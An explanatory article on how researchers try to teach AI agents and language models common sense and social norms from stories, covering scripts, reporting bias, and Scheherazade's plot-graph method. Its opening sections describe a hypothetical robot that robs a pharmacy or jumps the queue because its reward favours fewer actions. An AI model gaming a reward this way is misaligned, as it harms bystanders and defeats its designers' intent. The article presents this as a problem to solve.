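# Learning Common Sense and Social Norms from Stories

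## What stories can teach a machine, and the terms needed to follow it

Researchers in artificial intelligence use stories to try to teach programs common sense and social norms, the rules of everyday conduct that people follow but seldom write down, such as waiting one's turn or paying before leaving a shop. The stories show people keeping or breaking these rules. Much of the early work comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), where from 2012 Mark Riedl and his colleagues collected short accounts of ordinary outings. They later used such accounts to train agents, which are programs that choose actions. More recently, researchers have studied what chat systems learn from the stories in their training text.

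Riedl and his colleague Brent Harrison illustrated the problem with a robot that has to fetch a prescription for someone too ill to go out. *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016) quotes a passage from their paper in which the robot earns a large reward for getting the medicine and loses a small amount for each action it performs. Robbing the pharmacy takes fewer actions than waiting for the pharmacist, so robbery is the best solution to the problem as the designer posed it, even if the robot has no malice and its program has no bug.

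An example with invented numbers shows why banning robbery is not enough. Suppose the medicine is worth 100 points and each action subtracts 1. Robbery takes 6 actions and scores 94. Seeing a doctor, drawing money from the bank, queueing and paying takes 20 actions and scores 80. If the designer subtracts 50 points for robbery, its score falls to 44 and the honest route scores higher. But the agent may then discover that it can push to the front of the queue, which takes 15 actions and scores 85. If the designer bans queue-jumping as well, some other shortcut will score highest, perhaps picking up another customer's bag from the counter. Each ban removes one shortcut, but the agent still earns a higher score for using fewer actions.

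Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, wanted machines to learn values because programmers can hardly list every harmful behaviour in advance. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, saw the same danger in any agent whose only feedback is a measure of how well it does its task. Many of the offences are too small for anyone to think of banning. In a Science Friday radio interview, *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl mentioned cutting in line and insulting people as things a machine might do unintentionally while it optimises something else. A short general rule such as "break no law and offend nobody" would not solve the problem, because a program would need to know already which acts offend people in a pharmacy, and it doesn't.

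### Scripts and tacit knowledge

People manage without the list because they know how a visit to the pharmacy goes. Schank and Abelson, in *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding* (1977), called knowledge of this kind a script. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, a paper of 1975, had defined a script as a causal chain describing "the normal sequence of things in a familiar situation". The standard example is the restaurant. In the version that Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, adapted from the book, the script has:

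- roles, such as customer, waiter, cook and cashier;
- props, such as the menu, the food and the bill;
- conditions for starting: the customer is hungry and has money;
- four scenes (entering, ordering, eating, exiting), in which each step makes the next one possible;
- results: the customer is no longer hungry and has less money.

A script can branch, as when a customer either orders from a waitress or takes food from a cafeteria counter. Schank treated only eating and paying as crucial. Bower and colleagues doubted that even these were essential, since a person can visit a restaurant without eating. They preferred to think of a script as a loose family of occasions with many typical features and few, if any, obligatory ones.

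Schank and Abelson wanted scripts so that computers could understand stories, and their *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) describes SAM, a program that used scripts for this purpose. A three-line story from Bower and colleagues shows why scripts are needed. John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Any reader can tell that John ate the lasagna and received a bill, although the story mentions neither. In experiments by Bower and colleagues, people who had read such texts tended to confuse the steps they had read with steps that the script only implied. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use constantly but rarely state, and a script is a large block of it.

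Bower and colleagues tested whether people share the same scripts by asking Stanford undergraduates to list, in order, about 20 things that people generally do on a routine occasion. The 33 students who wrote about restaurants mentioned 730 actions in total, of which only four were unique to one person. When the researchers split the group in half and compared how often each half mentioned each action, the correlation was 0.88. Six actions met their highest threshold for agreement: being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. This is strong agreement, though the researchers themselves noted that Stanford undergraduates are a homogeneous group.

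All six actions are things to do rather than prohibitions. The students put paying before leaving, which excludes walking out without paying, though they wrote no rule against it. Scripts are attractive as an answer to the pharmacy problem because a description of the accepted sequence rules out many wrong ones without naming them.

Schank's paper also proposes plans, which are general-purpose ways of reaching a goal, for unfamiliar situations where an agent has no script. It sketches a plan for taking an object that somebody else controls. The options include asking, giving a reason, bargaining, stealing, threatening and overpowering, and one of the questions for choosing between them is "Am I honest?" The robot that robs the pharmacy has something like this plan without the question about honesty.

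### What people do and what people approve of

Even a complete and accurate script doesn't show what sort of rule it records. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what people in a group usually do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people usually do what others approve of, but they influence conduct differently. People follow descriptive norms because what everyone does seems sensible, and injunctive norms because they risk disapproval if they don't.

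Their first experiment separated the two in a hospital parking garage. The researchers either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter, put a large handbill under each car's windscreen wiper, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. The injunctive norm against littering was the same throughout, but 41% of visitors dropped the handbill when the floor was dirty and 11% when it was clean. When a passer-by first dropped a handbill, which drew attention to the state of the floor, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, reports that a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues again found that clean and dirty surroundings affected littering. Cialdini and colleagues had also predicted that a single piece of litter in a clean place would reduce littering, but the drop they found was not statistically significant. In the replication, by contrast,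 even one piece could lead people to litter.

The distinction matters for a machine that learns from stories. Counting what characters do across many stories yields at best a descriptive norm, and more exactly a norm of what tellers report. Inferring what people approve of takes a further assumption. Riedl supplied one in the *Science Friday* interview: people who tell a simple story for a computer's benefit tend to describe what should happen, so their characters stand in line, stay polite and do not steal. This assumption is plausible for a trip to the bank, and carries little risk there, because the typical visit and the approved visit are nearly the same. It is much less safe when what people do differs from what they approve of. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the example of organ donation, which many people think noble but far fewer sign up for. A program that counted honest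 accounts of what people do about donor registers would learn that ignoring them is the norm.

### Stories in place of a manual

Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, made the general case that computers could learn values from stories. He considered it intractable to hand-write a computer-readable user manual for humanity that covers any domain as complex as the real world, so he proposed using the collected fiction of different cultures instead. His goal was machine enculturation, which means instilling social norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers so that they relate to people better and avoid harming them or causing social disruption.

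The argument has several premises, some more secure than others. One is that stories carry tacit values. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots* quotes Riedl and Harrison's list of what they expected to find in stories, which includes social protocols, examples of proper and improper behaviour, and strategies for coping with adversity. Another premise, probably the strongest, is that people need no training to tell or understand stories. This also has a practical benefit. The usual alternative is to let an agent learn from demonstrations of a task, but Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl pointed out in *Learning from Stories* that a demonstrator must know the agent's surroundings in advance and often has to perform the task physically, which may be hard for elderly or disabled people. To tell a story about a task such as collecting a prescription, a person only needs to be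 able to describe how it is done.

The remaining premise is that what characters do in a story can demonstrate appropriate behaviour in a hypothetical situation. This premise is more open to objection, because characters also lie, cheat and shoot one another. Ira Flatow, the interviewer on *Science Friday*, objected that a machine that watched television would conclude that life is mostly gunfire. Riedl answered, without giving counts, that learning systems pick out the most prevalent patterns, that antiheroes are a small minority in a society's whole output, and that villains tend to be punished. His answer also depends on the step from prevalence to approval discussed above, and on the program being able to tell a protagonist from an antagonist and a reward from a punishment, which is difficult for a program that cannot yet understand stories.

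Riedl expected that mining values from fiction would probably require human-level comprehension of narrative, because texts rarely make their values explicit. Stories also skip events, jump back and forth in time, and contain actions that a given machine cannot perform. He added that a story interesting enough to tell is in some sense an outlier, which is a problem for a method that looks for what is common. However, a written story can spell out what a character is thinking, which a physical demonstration cannot do. He concluded only that enculturation through stories "may be feasible". In Georgia Tech's news release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), he called Quixote, the system he and Harrison built on these ideas, a primitive first step towards general moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose.

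### Learning from reward and learning from text

The pharmacy robot would learn to rob through reinforcement learning, and Quixote uses the same method to steer an agent away from robbery. *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of MIT course notes, describes the method as a cycle. The agent observes the current state (for instance, where it stands and what it is carrying), takes an action, receives a reward, observes the new state, and begins again. The reward function is the rule that assigns a numerical reward to each step. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy has the largest expected total reward.

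Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, formalize this as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state after an action, and R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. Stories don't have this property, since an event on the first page can matter on the last.

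To find a policy Harrison and Riedl used Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s, and after every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. This example uses α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the values Harrison and Riedl chose, with the invented scores from above and all estimates starting at zero. Acting at random, the agent grabs the medicine from the counter. It receives 100 − 1 = 99, the episode ends, and its estimate for grabbing rises to 49.5. On its next visit it steps from the door to the counter and receives −1, and its estimate for that step rises to 0.5 × (−1 + 49.5) = 24.25. Value spreads backwards from the medicine to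 the actions that led to it, and over many thousands of episodes the actions along the shortest route come to have the highest estimates.

The agent never receives instructions. The Gureckis Lab's teaching notes explain that a reward indicates how good an action was, but not what to do instead. If being polite never changes the reward, the agent can't learn politeness from it. Harrison and Riedl therefore expected an agent rewarded only for bringing home the drugs to steal them, and they proposed using stories to write the reward function.

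Language models, the programs behind chat systems, can learn from stories without anyone first converting them into a reward function. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers using an enormous body of text, so that it gets better at predicting each next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. In fine-tuning, they continue the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples or ratings, usually so that the model answers as the Assistant, the helpful character that a chat model plays. Developers can use stories at either stage.

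### Extracting, filtering and testing

Every method of learning norms from stories involves the same three tasks. One is to extract what many stories share. Bower and colleagues did this by hand, grouping paraphrases, counting them and putting them in their usual order. Scheherazade, the Georgia Tech system that supplied Quixote with its patterns, does it automatically. The US defence research agency DARPA says Scheherazade can handle any topic on which people generally agree about the main events. That includes restaurants and pharmacies but seems to exclude most of what people argue about.

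Filtering means removing what the stories do not share. Bower and colleagues kept an action in their published norms only if at least a quarter of the students had mentioned it. Quixote's cleaning step groups sentences by meaning and discards any sentence that fits no group. Such filters remove mistakes and one teller's personal habits, but they also remove rare but important knowledge, such as what to do when the pharmacist refuses the prescription, if only one teller included it.

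The last task is to test the system in situations the stories did not cover. A robot that queues politely after training on a hundred pharmacy stories may have learned something about courtesy, or it may have learned one routine for one shop. To find out which, a tester has to change the circumstances and look for unlisted behaviour, which is unwanted conduct that nobody named to the system in training. In the strictest tests, nobody has named it to the tester either. Finding situations the stories did not cover is harder with a language model than with a simulated pharmacy, because a researcher knows which stories were used for the pharmacy, but no one person could read all of a language model's pretraining text.

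## Which stories to collect, and why most leave out the obvious

Most stories leave out that customers queue and pay, so a program can't learn this from them. Someone telling a friend about a trip to the pharmacy will complain about getting the wrong pills but won't mention the queue, because the friend already knows about queues. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it happens reporting bias.

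They demonstrated it with Google's counts of words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

"Murdered" is almost four times as common as "breathed", even though everyone breathes all day and very few people commit murder. The last two rows matter most for social norms, since people seem to write about punctuality mainly when somebody is late. Part of the count for "was late" must come from sentences about the hour ("it was late"). But the same bias appears in the output of Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims. From a large collection of books, news, Wikipedia pages and weblogs, Knext extracted 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and 14 of the claim that a person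 may be on time.

Repetition doesn't make such claims much more trustworthy. Van Durme and colleagues had 480 of Knext's claims rated. Claims found at least twice got higher ratings than claims found once, but ratings stayed roughly level with further repetition.

Gordon and Van Durme traced the bias to two habits of communication. The first is what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the second half follows from the first. The second habit is to talk about what interests people, however rare it is. The strength of the bias also varies with the kind of writing, so an encyclopedia and a novel leave out different things. People hardly ever write down some knowledge, such as the fact that they can't walk through walls.

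### What an unusual event implies

Reporting bias explains Riedl's remark that stories worth telling are outliers. A newspaper prints what set one bank robbery apart, so a program that reads many such accounts may never learn what most bank robberies have in common. As a partial solution, Riedl noted that storytellers often describe an unexpected event in an otherwise typical situation, so a reader can infer that the opposite of that event is normal.

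Gordon and Van Durme listed kinds of sentences that allow this inference. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes the norm that people use money to buy things.

A complaint about a broken social norm can show both what people usually do and how someone feels when they don't. If a customer complains that a man pushed in front of her at the pharmacy, a reader learns that people usually wait their turn and that she disapproves of those who don't. A story in which everyone queues quietly shows only the usual behavior.

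However, the program has to identify the surprising event. The word "but" helps in the sentence about the glass, but many stories have no such marker, and a program that misses the surprise will record the queue-jumping as something customers normally do. Indirect phrases also carry some of the bias, since writers refer far more often to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed". Gordon and Van Durme thought that, at worst, reporting bias might limit how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text, though they left the question open.

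### Mining news and weblogs

One response is to collect so much text that even rarely stated steps turn up somewhere. Chambers and Jurafsky (2008) tried this with 1,007,227 news documents in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*. They wanted a program to discover script-like sequences without being told which topics to look for. Their main idea was to follow one character, the protagonist, through each document and assume that verbs sharing a protagonist probably belong to the same story.

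The program records each event as a verb together with the protagonist's grammatical role. If Ann pushes Bob and Bob falls, Bob's events are (push, object) and (fall, subject). The roles show that the person who falls is the one who was pushed, which a list of verbs alone would not. A narrative event chain is a set of such events with a common protagonist, partly ordered by time.

To decide whether two events belong together, the program uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often the events share a protagonist with how often they would do so by chance:

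pmi(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) × P(b) ) ]

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the program follows 10,000 characters through the news. Of these, 100 plead to a charge, 200 are convicted, and 40 are in both groups. If the two events were unrelated, about 2 characters would be in both groups (1% × 2% of 10,000). The actual count is 20 times higher, so the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. Now suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 characters say something, including 30 of the 100 who plead. Chance would produce the same overlap, so the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. "Say" accompanies "plead" almost as often as "convict" does, but only because newspapers quote so many people.

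To extend a chain, the program adds up each candidate event's PMI with every event already in the chain and ranks the candidates by their totals. For a protagonist who pleaded, admitted something and was convicted, it ranked "sentenced" first, followed by "paroled" and "fired".

Chambers and Jurafsky tested the program with a task they called the narrative cloze. They took 69 news stories, listed the protagonist's events by hand, removed one event at a time, and had the program rank about 9,000 candidate verbs for the gap. Across 740 tests, the correct verb ranked 1,160th on average. A baseline that counted verbs appearing anywhere in the same document ranked it 1,826th, so following the protagonist improved the average rank by 36.5%. As the researchers added more years of news, the protagonist method improved while the baseline got worse.

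A rank of 1,160 is still far from a usable script, but Chambers and Jurafsky meant the test only for comparing systems and didn't claim that people could solve it. Their finished chains are easier to judge. One about criminal prosecution was remarkably accurate. Another, about employment, had the right core but also included being born, graduating and dying, which the program picked up from obituaries.

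News is therefore a reasonable source for learning what happens to people the police arrest, but a bad one for learning how to behave in a shop, because reporters don't write about customers who pay and leave.

Personal weblogs are closer to everyday life. Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011), in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, used them to answer questions about cause and effect. (This is Andrew Gordon, not the Jonathan Gordon who wrote about reporting bias.) One test question is: "The man lost his balance on the ladder. What happened as a result?" The two possible answers are that he fell off the ladder and that he climbed up it. The program picks the answer whose words are more strongly associated with the words in the question. It measures association with PMI, counting how often words occur within 25 words of each other in the stories.

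In *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) compared the program's results on 500 questions using two collections of weblog stories. With nearly one million stories, it answered 65.2% correctly. With 10.4 million, which the researchers had extracted from 621 million weblog entries, it answered 65.4% correctly. That is one more correct answer, which is not a statistically significant gain. Guessing would score 50%, and people score 99%.

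The choice of text seems to have mattered more than the amount. The same kind of count over the books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, scored 58.8%, although the books contained about eight times as much text as the smaller weblog collection. Two systems built on news scored 61.8% and 63.4%, but the difference between these scores and the weblog results was not statistically significant.

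Gordon and colleagues doubted that large text collections could readily supply the information needed to answer such questions, and they were certain that counting nearby words was not enough. The second judgement is safer, because the plateau in their results shows only the limit of that crude method. A program that makes better use of each sentence might still gain from more text.

### Paying people to state the obvious

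The Georgia Tech group took a different course and commissioned the stories it needed. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, hired anonymous workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each task named a situation, such as going to a fast-food restaurant, and asked for a short account of its typical events. The workers had to follow writing rules:

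- refer to characters by proper names, using a supplied cast for the common roles, so that the program never has to work out who "she" is;
- put one activity in each sentence;
- use one verb per sentence, and avoid conditionals and compound or complex sentences.

The rules let the program avoid language tasks that software of the time handled badly, such as matching pronouns to people. In the news experiment, Chambers and Jurafsky's results became 5.7% worse when they replaced their tool for this task with simple matching of names.

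In one sample story from the restaurant task, John drives to the restaurant, stands in line, orders food, waits for it, sits down and eats. In another, Mary looks at the menu, decides what to order, orders a burger, finds a seat and eats. These stories are useful because they describe events too ordinary for people to recount in conversation. The workers mentioned details such as standing in line because they knew the reader wanted the usual course of events.

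Even so, the stories leave out some steps. Mary never stands in line. The printed samples end with the customers eating, and neither has paid, though most fast-food restaurants take payment with the order. Li and colleagues expected workers to omit steps, so they combined many accounts by clustering sentences that describe the same step and working out the usual order.

First results in a companion paper, *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, suggested that about 40 stories were enough for one situation. The group used 30 fast-food stories, averaging 7.6 steps, and 38 stories about taking a date to the cinema, averaging 10.7. By comparison, a simple hand-written model of restaurant behaviour had needed 87 rules, and a game about attending a school prom had needed more than 5,000.

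Li and colleagues thought the method could also cover rare situations such as submarine accidents, because experts often find it easier to convey tacit knowledge through stories.

The drawback of this control is that a person has to choose every situation in advance, and also had to specify the roles by hand. A designer who commissions stories no longer has to list every offence a robot might commit in a pharmacy, but still has to think of asking for stories about pharmacies. If nobody commissions stories about hospital waiting rooms, the program learns nothing about them.

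The writing rules exclude some knowledge too. Many norms are conditional, such as the rule that a customer who receives too much change should give it back. Workers may not write "if", so they can only include this rule by telling a story in which it happens, and few will. The cinema stories did contain some unusual social events, including "Sally slaps John", but each appeared so rarely that the program had trouble grouping them.

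An alternative is to use existing texts that state the obvious on purpose. Riedl suggested children's books and television programmes about what to expect at the doctor's or on the first day of school, and Al Nahian and colleagues later used a children's comic about good and bad behaviour. Li and colleagues looked at how-to websites, but found that they left out very common situations and mixed instructions with recommendations and complicated conditions.

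### Reporting bias in language models

Language models learn from the same kind of web text that Gordon and Van Durme examined, but far more of it. The clearest recent evidence that quantity alone doesn't remove the bias comes from models that combine images and text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) observed in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that a person who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to record that 37 people are standing behind a field. They looked in the training captions for language about position, number, time and absence. They estimated that in LAION, a web collection with billions of captions, only 0.1% actually described where things were relative to each other, and another 0.1% described what was absent.

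Open-source models averaged 54 points below people on questions that needed these skills. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not produce the missing skills, and captions written by a language model had the same gaps. More demanding instructions did help. With them, annotators produced two to three times as many descriptions of number and position for the same photographs. Further training on captions collected with instructions written to elicit such details improved a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues had used the same remedy for stories.

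The shortage of negation in captions suggests that stories may also leave out the things that norms stop people from doing. A storyteller has as little reason to mention that a customer did not rob the till as a caption writer has to mention that a picture contains no parrots. But captions are much shorter than stories, and Kamath and colleagues thought that large collections of common-sense statements written for the purpose had overcome the older problem of text mentioning murder more often than breathing.

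The evidence is less direct for models that only read text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models retain knowledge less reliably when it appears rarely in their training text. An obvious rule can be rare in text because everybody knows it, and models would then retain it less reliably, as they do obscure facts. But people constantly write sentences that presuppose obvious rules, and a model may learn the rules from those sentences.

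*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) compared how strongly people and models treated statements as common sense, including one about drying off as the last step of a shower. The closest models had a correlation of 0.41 to 0.43 with people, compared with a human baseline of 0.60. Those models included Falcon-180B and Mixtral-8x7B, which are several generations old, so the gap may well have narrowed.

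Researchers now also ask language models for scripts directly. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten times for a numbered list of the main events in an average person's daily routine, with one sentence per event. The researchers then merged the answers into a standard sequence. The format is close to the one Li and colleagues required of their workers, but all ten answers came from one model rather than from ten people with their own experiences. The researchers used the sequence to label what people said, so the study doesn't establish how accurate it is as a script.

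Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, covering practical procedures, in *How2Everything*. They extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages and set aside 7,000 of the procedures for testing. A model receives a goal, a list of resources and a number of steps, and writes the procedure. A second model, which agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time, then checks for critical failures, meaning faults that would prevent the user from reaching the goal or make the steps unusable.

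Scores rose clearly with model size, and further training with the second model's verdicts as the reward added more than 10 points for each of three models. Models still leave out steps. When asked how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment, one model had the seller notify the co-owners and then complete the sale. It omitted the 30-day wait, which protects the co-owners by giving them time to decide whether to buy the share themselves.

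The test caught this omission because the wait is a legal requirement for the sale. It would be less likely to catch a procedure that is only inconsiderate, because a critical failure is defined by whether the user reaches the goal. For example, instructions for collecting a prescription could pass even if the first step were to push to the front of the queue.

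## How shared events and their order are extracted from many accounts

Sixty people who describe the same outing will choose different words, skip different steps and sometimes disagree about the order. Scheherazade combines their accounts into a plot graph, which is a graph of the events in a situation. Li (2015), in *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*, gives the fullest description of the method. A plot graph, in Li's definition, has five parts:

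- events, such as paying or leaving;
- precedence relations, or arrows: an arrow from A to B means that A always happens before B;
- mutual exclusions, which are pairs of events that never happen in the same version of the story;
- optional events, which a version may skip;
- conditional events, which can happen only if the version skips a particular optional event.

Scheherazade starts with no list of possible actions, so it has to find the events in the sentences. An earlier project, The Restaurant Game, learned from people playing in a virtual restaurant. It had such a list because the game's designers had fixed what players could do.

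The six accounts below are invented examples that follow the writing rules Li and colleagues gave their workers. The rest of this section shows how to turn them into a graph.

1. John called the pharmacy. John entered the pharmacy. John stood in line. John told Sally his name. Sally handed John the medicine. John paid Sally. John left.
2. John phoned the pharmacy. John walked into the store. John waited in line. John gave Sally his name. Sally gave John the pills. John paid for the pills. John left the store.
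3. John phoned the pharmacy. John entered the store. John gave Sally his name. John paid Sally. John looked at the magazines. Sally handed John the pills. John left.
4. John walked into the pharmacy. John joined the line. John told Sally his name. John waited for the medicine. John paid Sally. Sally handed John the bottle. John left.
5. John entered the pharmacy. John stood in line. John gave Sally his name. John waited for the pills. John paid with cash. Sally gave John the pills. John left the pharmacy.
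6. John entered the store. John told Sally his name. Sally asked John about his allergies. John waited for his pills. John paid. Sally handed John the pills. John walked out.

### From sentences to events

The program first measures how similar any two sentences are. A parser breaks each sentence into grammatical relations between pairs of words. In "John gave Sally his name", "John" is the subject of "gave" and "name" is its direct object. The program compares only relations of the same type, so a subject is never compared with an object. This helps it distinguish "John gave Sally his name" from "Sally gave John the pills", which share most of their words.

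When two relations have the same type, their similarity is the average of two word similarities. The program computes these using WordNet, a database that links word meanings to the broader categories they belong to. It finds the most specific category that contains both words, and the rarer that category is in ordinary text, the more similar the words are. Relations further from the main word of the sentence count for less because they usually carry minor details. A pair directly attached to the main word has a weight of 1, and a pair one level further down has a weight of about 0.67.

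A sentence may contain several relations of the same type, so there may be more than one way to pair them with the relations in another sentence. The program uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, then takes the weighted average of the pairs' scores. For example, "John bought popcorn" and "John purchased snacks" have a subject pair and an object pair. If "bought" and "purchased" have a similarity of 1 and "popcorn" and "snacks" have 0.6, the subject pair scores 1 and the object pair scores (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. With equal weights, the sentences score 0.9.

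A couple at the cinema may wait in line for tickets and again for popcorn, and grammar and vocabulary are not enough to tell such repeated steps apart. The program therefore adds a smaller term for how far through its story each sentence comes. When Li and colleagues added this term, the purity of their movie-date clusters (the share of sentences that belong to the main event of their cluster) rose from 0.64 to 0.72. The purity of the fast-food clusters hardly changed, going from 0.831 to 0.836.

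To form the clusters, Scheherazade uses OPTICS, an algorithm that finds places where many points lie close together. The user sets a minimum cluster size, m. For each sentence, OPTICS computes a core distance, which is the radius that takes in its nearest m − 1 neighbours. A sentence with many close paraphrases has a short core distance, and an odd sentence has a long one. The algorithm then visits every sentence, always moving next to the one with the lowest reachability distance. The reachability of sentence o from sentence p is:

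reachability(o, p) = max [ core distance(p), distance(o, p) ]

A bar chart of these values, in the order the algorithm visits the sentences, has valleys where it moves among paraphrases and peaks where it has to jump to a less similar sentence. The program turns each valley into a cluster and leaves the sentences on the peaks unclustered. Li had so few sentences that the charts were jagged, so the program accepts a valley only if the bars drop far enough and then stay fairly level.

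If the minimum cluster size were 3 and the program made no mistakes, it would form eight clusters from the six pharmacy accounts: phoning ahead (3 sentences), entering (6), standing in line (4), giving a name (6), waiting for the medicine (3), paying (6), receiving the medicine (6) and leaving (6). The sentences about magazines and allergies fit none of these clusters, so the program would discard them.

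In practice, the clusters contain mistakes. Li collected stories about nine situations, grouped the sentences by hand, and compared the program's clusters with these groups. Precision measures how often the program was right to put sentences together, and recall measures how much of the hand-made grouping it recovered.

| Situation | Stories | Events found by hand | Sentences outside any event | Precision | Recall | Purity |
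|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant | 30 | 21 | 3% | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Movie date | 78 | 56 | 21% | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Bank robbery | 60 | 44 | 23% | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Airport procedures | 61 | 49 | 27% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Making coffee | 36 | 35 | 42% | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Pumping petrol | 59 | 41 | 7% | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Pharmacy | 69 | 58 | 17% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
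| Discovering an affair | 79 | 59 | 40% | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Wedding proposal | 37 | 26 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Precision is higher than recall in every row, so the program's typical mistake is to leave a sentence out of the cluster where it belongs. Li considered this less serious than putting a sentence in the wrong cluster. That seems right, since a missing sentence only weakens the later counts, while a misplaced one adds false evidence to them.

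Li attributed the poor results on the coffee and proposal stories partly to irrelevant sentences and partly to the small number of stories. But irrelevant sentences can't be the whole explanation, because the petrol stories had few of them and the lowest purity. Small clusters may partly explain the low purity for petrol, where 12 of the 41 events each accounted for less than 1% of the sentences.

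Li also tried a statistical model that represents sentences as short word sequences and ignores grammar. It had lower precision and purity in all nine situations but higher recall in seven. In a preliminary trial on the bank stories, crowd workers moved misplaced sentences to where they belonged, which may raise purity to about 90%.

### From events to an order

To decide whether event A comes before event B, the program looks at the stories that mention both. Suppose n stories do, and A comes first in k of them. Li defines the confidence in "A before B" as:

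confidence = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, for i from 1 to k − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i stories out of n. Apart from leaving out the case of zero heads, the formula gives the probability that n tosses of a fair coin would produce fewer than k heads. High confidence therefore means that chance alone would seldom produce so one-sided a count. The program draws an arrow if the confidence exceeds a threshold, Tp, of at least 0.5. These are some of the results for the six pharmacy accounts with Tp = 0.7:

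| Possible arrow | Stories with both | In this order | Confidence | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enter → give name | 6 | 6 | 0.97 | yes |
| stand in line → give name | 4 | 4 | 0.88 | yes |
| phone ahead → enter | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | yes |
| give name → wait for medicine | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | yes |
| pay → receive medicine | 6 | 4 | 0.64 | no |
| phone ahead → stand in line | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | no |

The stories that include both events in the last pair always put them in the same order, but there are too few of these stories. The pair doesn't need its own arrow, because John phones before he enters and enters before he stands in line. The row above it is more troublesome, because the designer's choice of Tp determines whether the graph contains a small social rule. With Tp = 0.7, John may pay before or after he receives the medicine, but with Tp = 0.6 he must pay first.

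Li found that no single threshold suited every part of a graph and proposed two remedies. The first, smart thresholding, starts with a high threshold (about 0.7) and then restores some of the rejected arrows. For each pair of events, the program compares D_G, their distance apart in the graph, with D_N, their average distance apart in the stories. If two events are usually three steps apart in the stories but only one arrow apart in the graph, a missing arrow may explain the difference. The error of the whole graph is the average of the squared differences:

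error = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ (D_G − D_N)²

The program starts with the pairs that are furthest out of place and tries arrows that would correct them. It keeps an arrow only if the arrow lowers the error and creates no loop. Across 32 parameter settings, Li and colleagues found that this repair reduced the error by an average of 21.0% for the fast-food graph and 7.5% for the movie-date graph. Li also describes a more aggressive version that keeps every arrow unless it creates a loop, even if the error rises. Its graphs were closer to human intuition in some situations.

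Different stories can support arrows from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Each arrow may pass the threshold, but together they form a loop in which no event can happen first. Raising the threshold until the loop disappears would also delete good arrows elsewhere.

Li's second remedy treats the whole graph as one constrained optimisation problem. Each event i gets a level l_i, which is a positive whole number. Each possible arrow gets a variable x_ij, which is 1 if the program keeps the arrow from i to j and 0 if it drops it. The program then solves:

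maximise Σ x_ij × [ log confidence(i, j) − log Tp ]

subject to l_j − x_ij × l_i ≥ 1, for every i and j

If the program keeps an arrow, the constraint puts j on a higher level than i. Every kept arrow therefore leads upwards, so no path can return to its starting point. If the program drops the arrow, the constraint requires only that l_j be at least 1, which is always true. Suppose three arrows form a loop and have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with Tp = 0.5. They contribute 0.59, 0.47 and 0.18 to the total, so the program drops the third arrow, which contributes the least.

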